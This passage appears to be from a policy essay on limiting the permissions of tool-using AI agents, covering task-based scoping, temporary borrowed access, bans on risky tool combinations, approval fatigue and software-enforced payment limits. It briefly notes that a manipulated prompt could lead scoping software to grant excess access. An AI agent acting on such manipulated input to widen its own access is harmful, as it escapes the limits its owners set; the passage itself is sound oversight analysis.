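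General-purpose agents are harder to restrict. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant whose login to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. It needs only two read-only tools to summarize the open issues in one repository, but the user may next ask it to fix a failing build, which requires writing code. Any fixed set of permissions will be too broad for the first task or too narrow for the second. *Permission Denied* (2026) adds that a strict enough policy can forbid an action that the task requires.

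*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) replies that software can work out an agent's permissions for each task, because the task arrives as text. Companies settled for permissions by job role because nobody could reissue an employee's access for every task. However, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated prompt may lead the software to grant more access than the user intended. Parkinson and colleagues would instead let an agent borrow extra access for a limited time, within bounds set by its owner, and would forbid some combinations, such as the lethal trifecta. They present this as a research proposal and have not shown that it works in practice. A legislature could still adopt only the ban on combinations, since it applies whatever the task is.

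The last objection is that a legal criterion would produce paperwork and approvals given without thought. Larry Maccherone's criticism of approval gates suggests the same concern, as does AmChamSG's preference for existing certifications over new requirements for agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite some evidence for it in one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests were probably harmless, but a manager who has to approve 200 payments a day is unlikely to read them all. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow "becomes impractical at scale".

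This objection mostly doesn't apply to limits built into software. If the payment system accepts only approved invoices and recorded bank accounts, nobody has to click anything, and an inspector can test the limit by trying to break it. A general duty to grant the "minimum necessary" would be the easiest kind of rule to satisfy on paper, because the manufacturer could rewrite its task description. A rule about a few named operations, such as payments and changes to bank details, would be harder to evade, but it would not cover most of the agent's 13 surplus operations.
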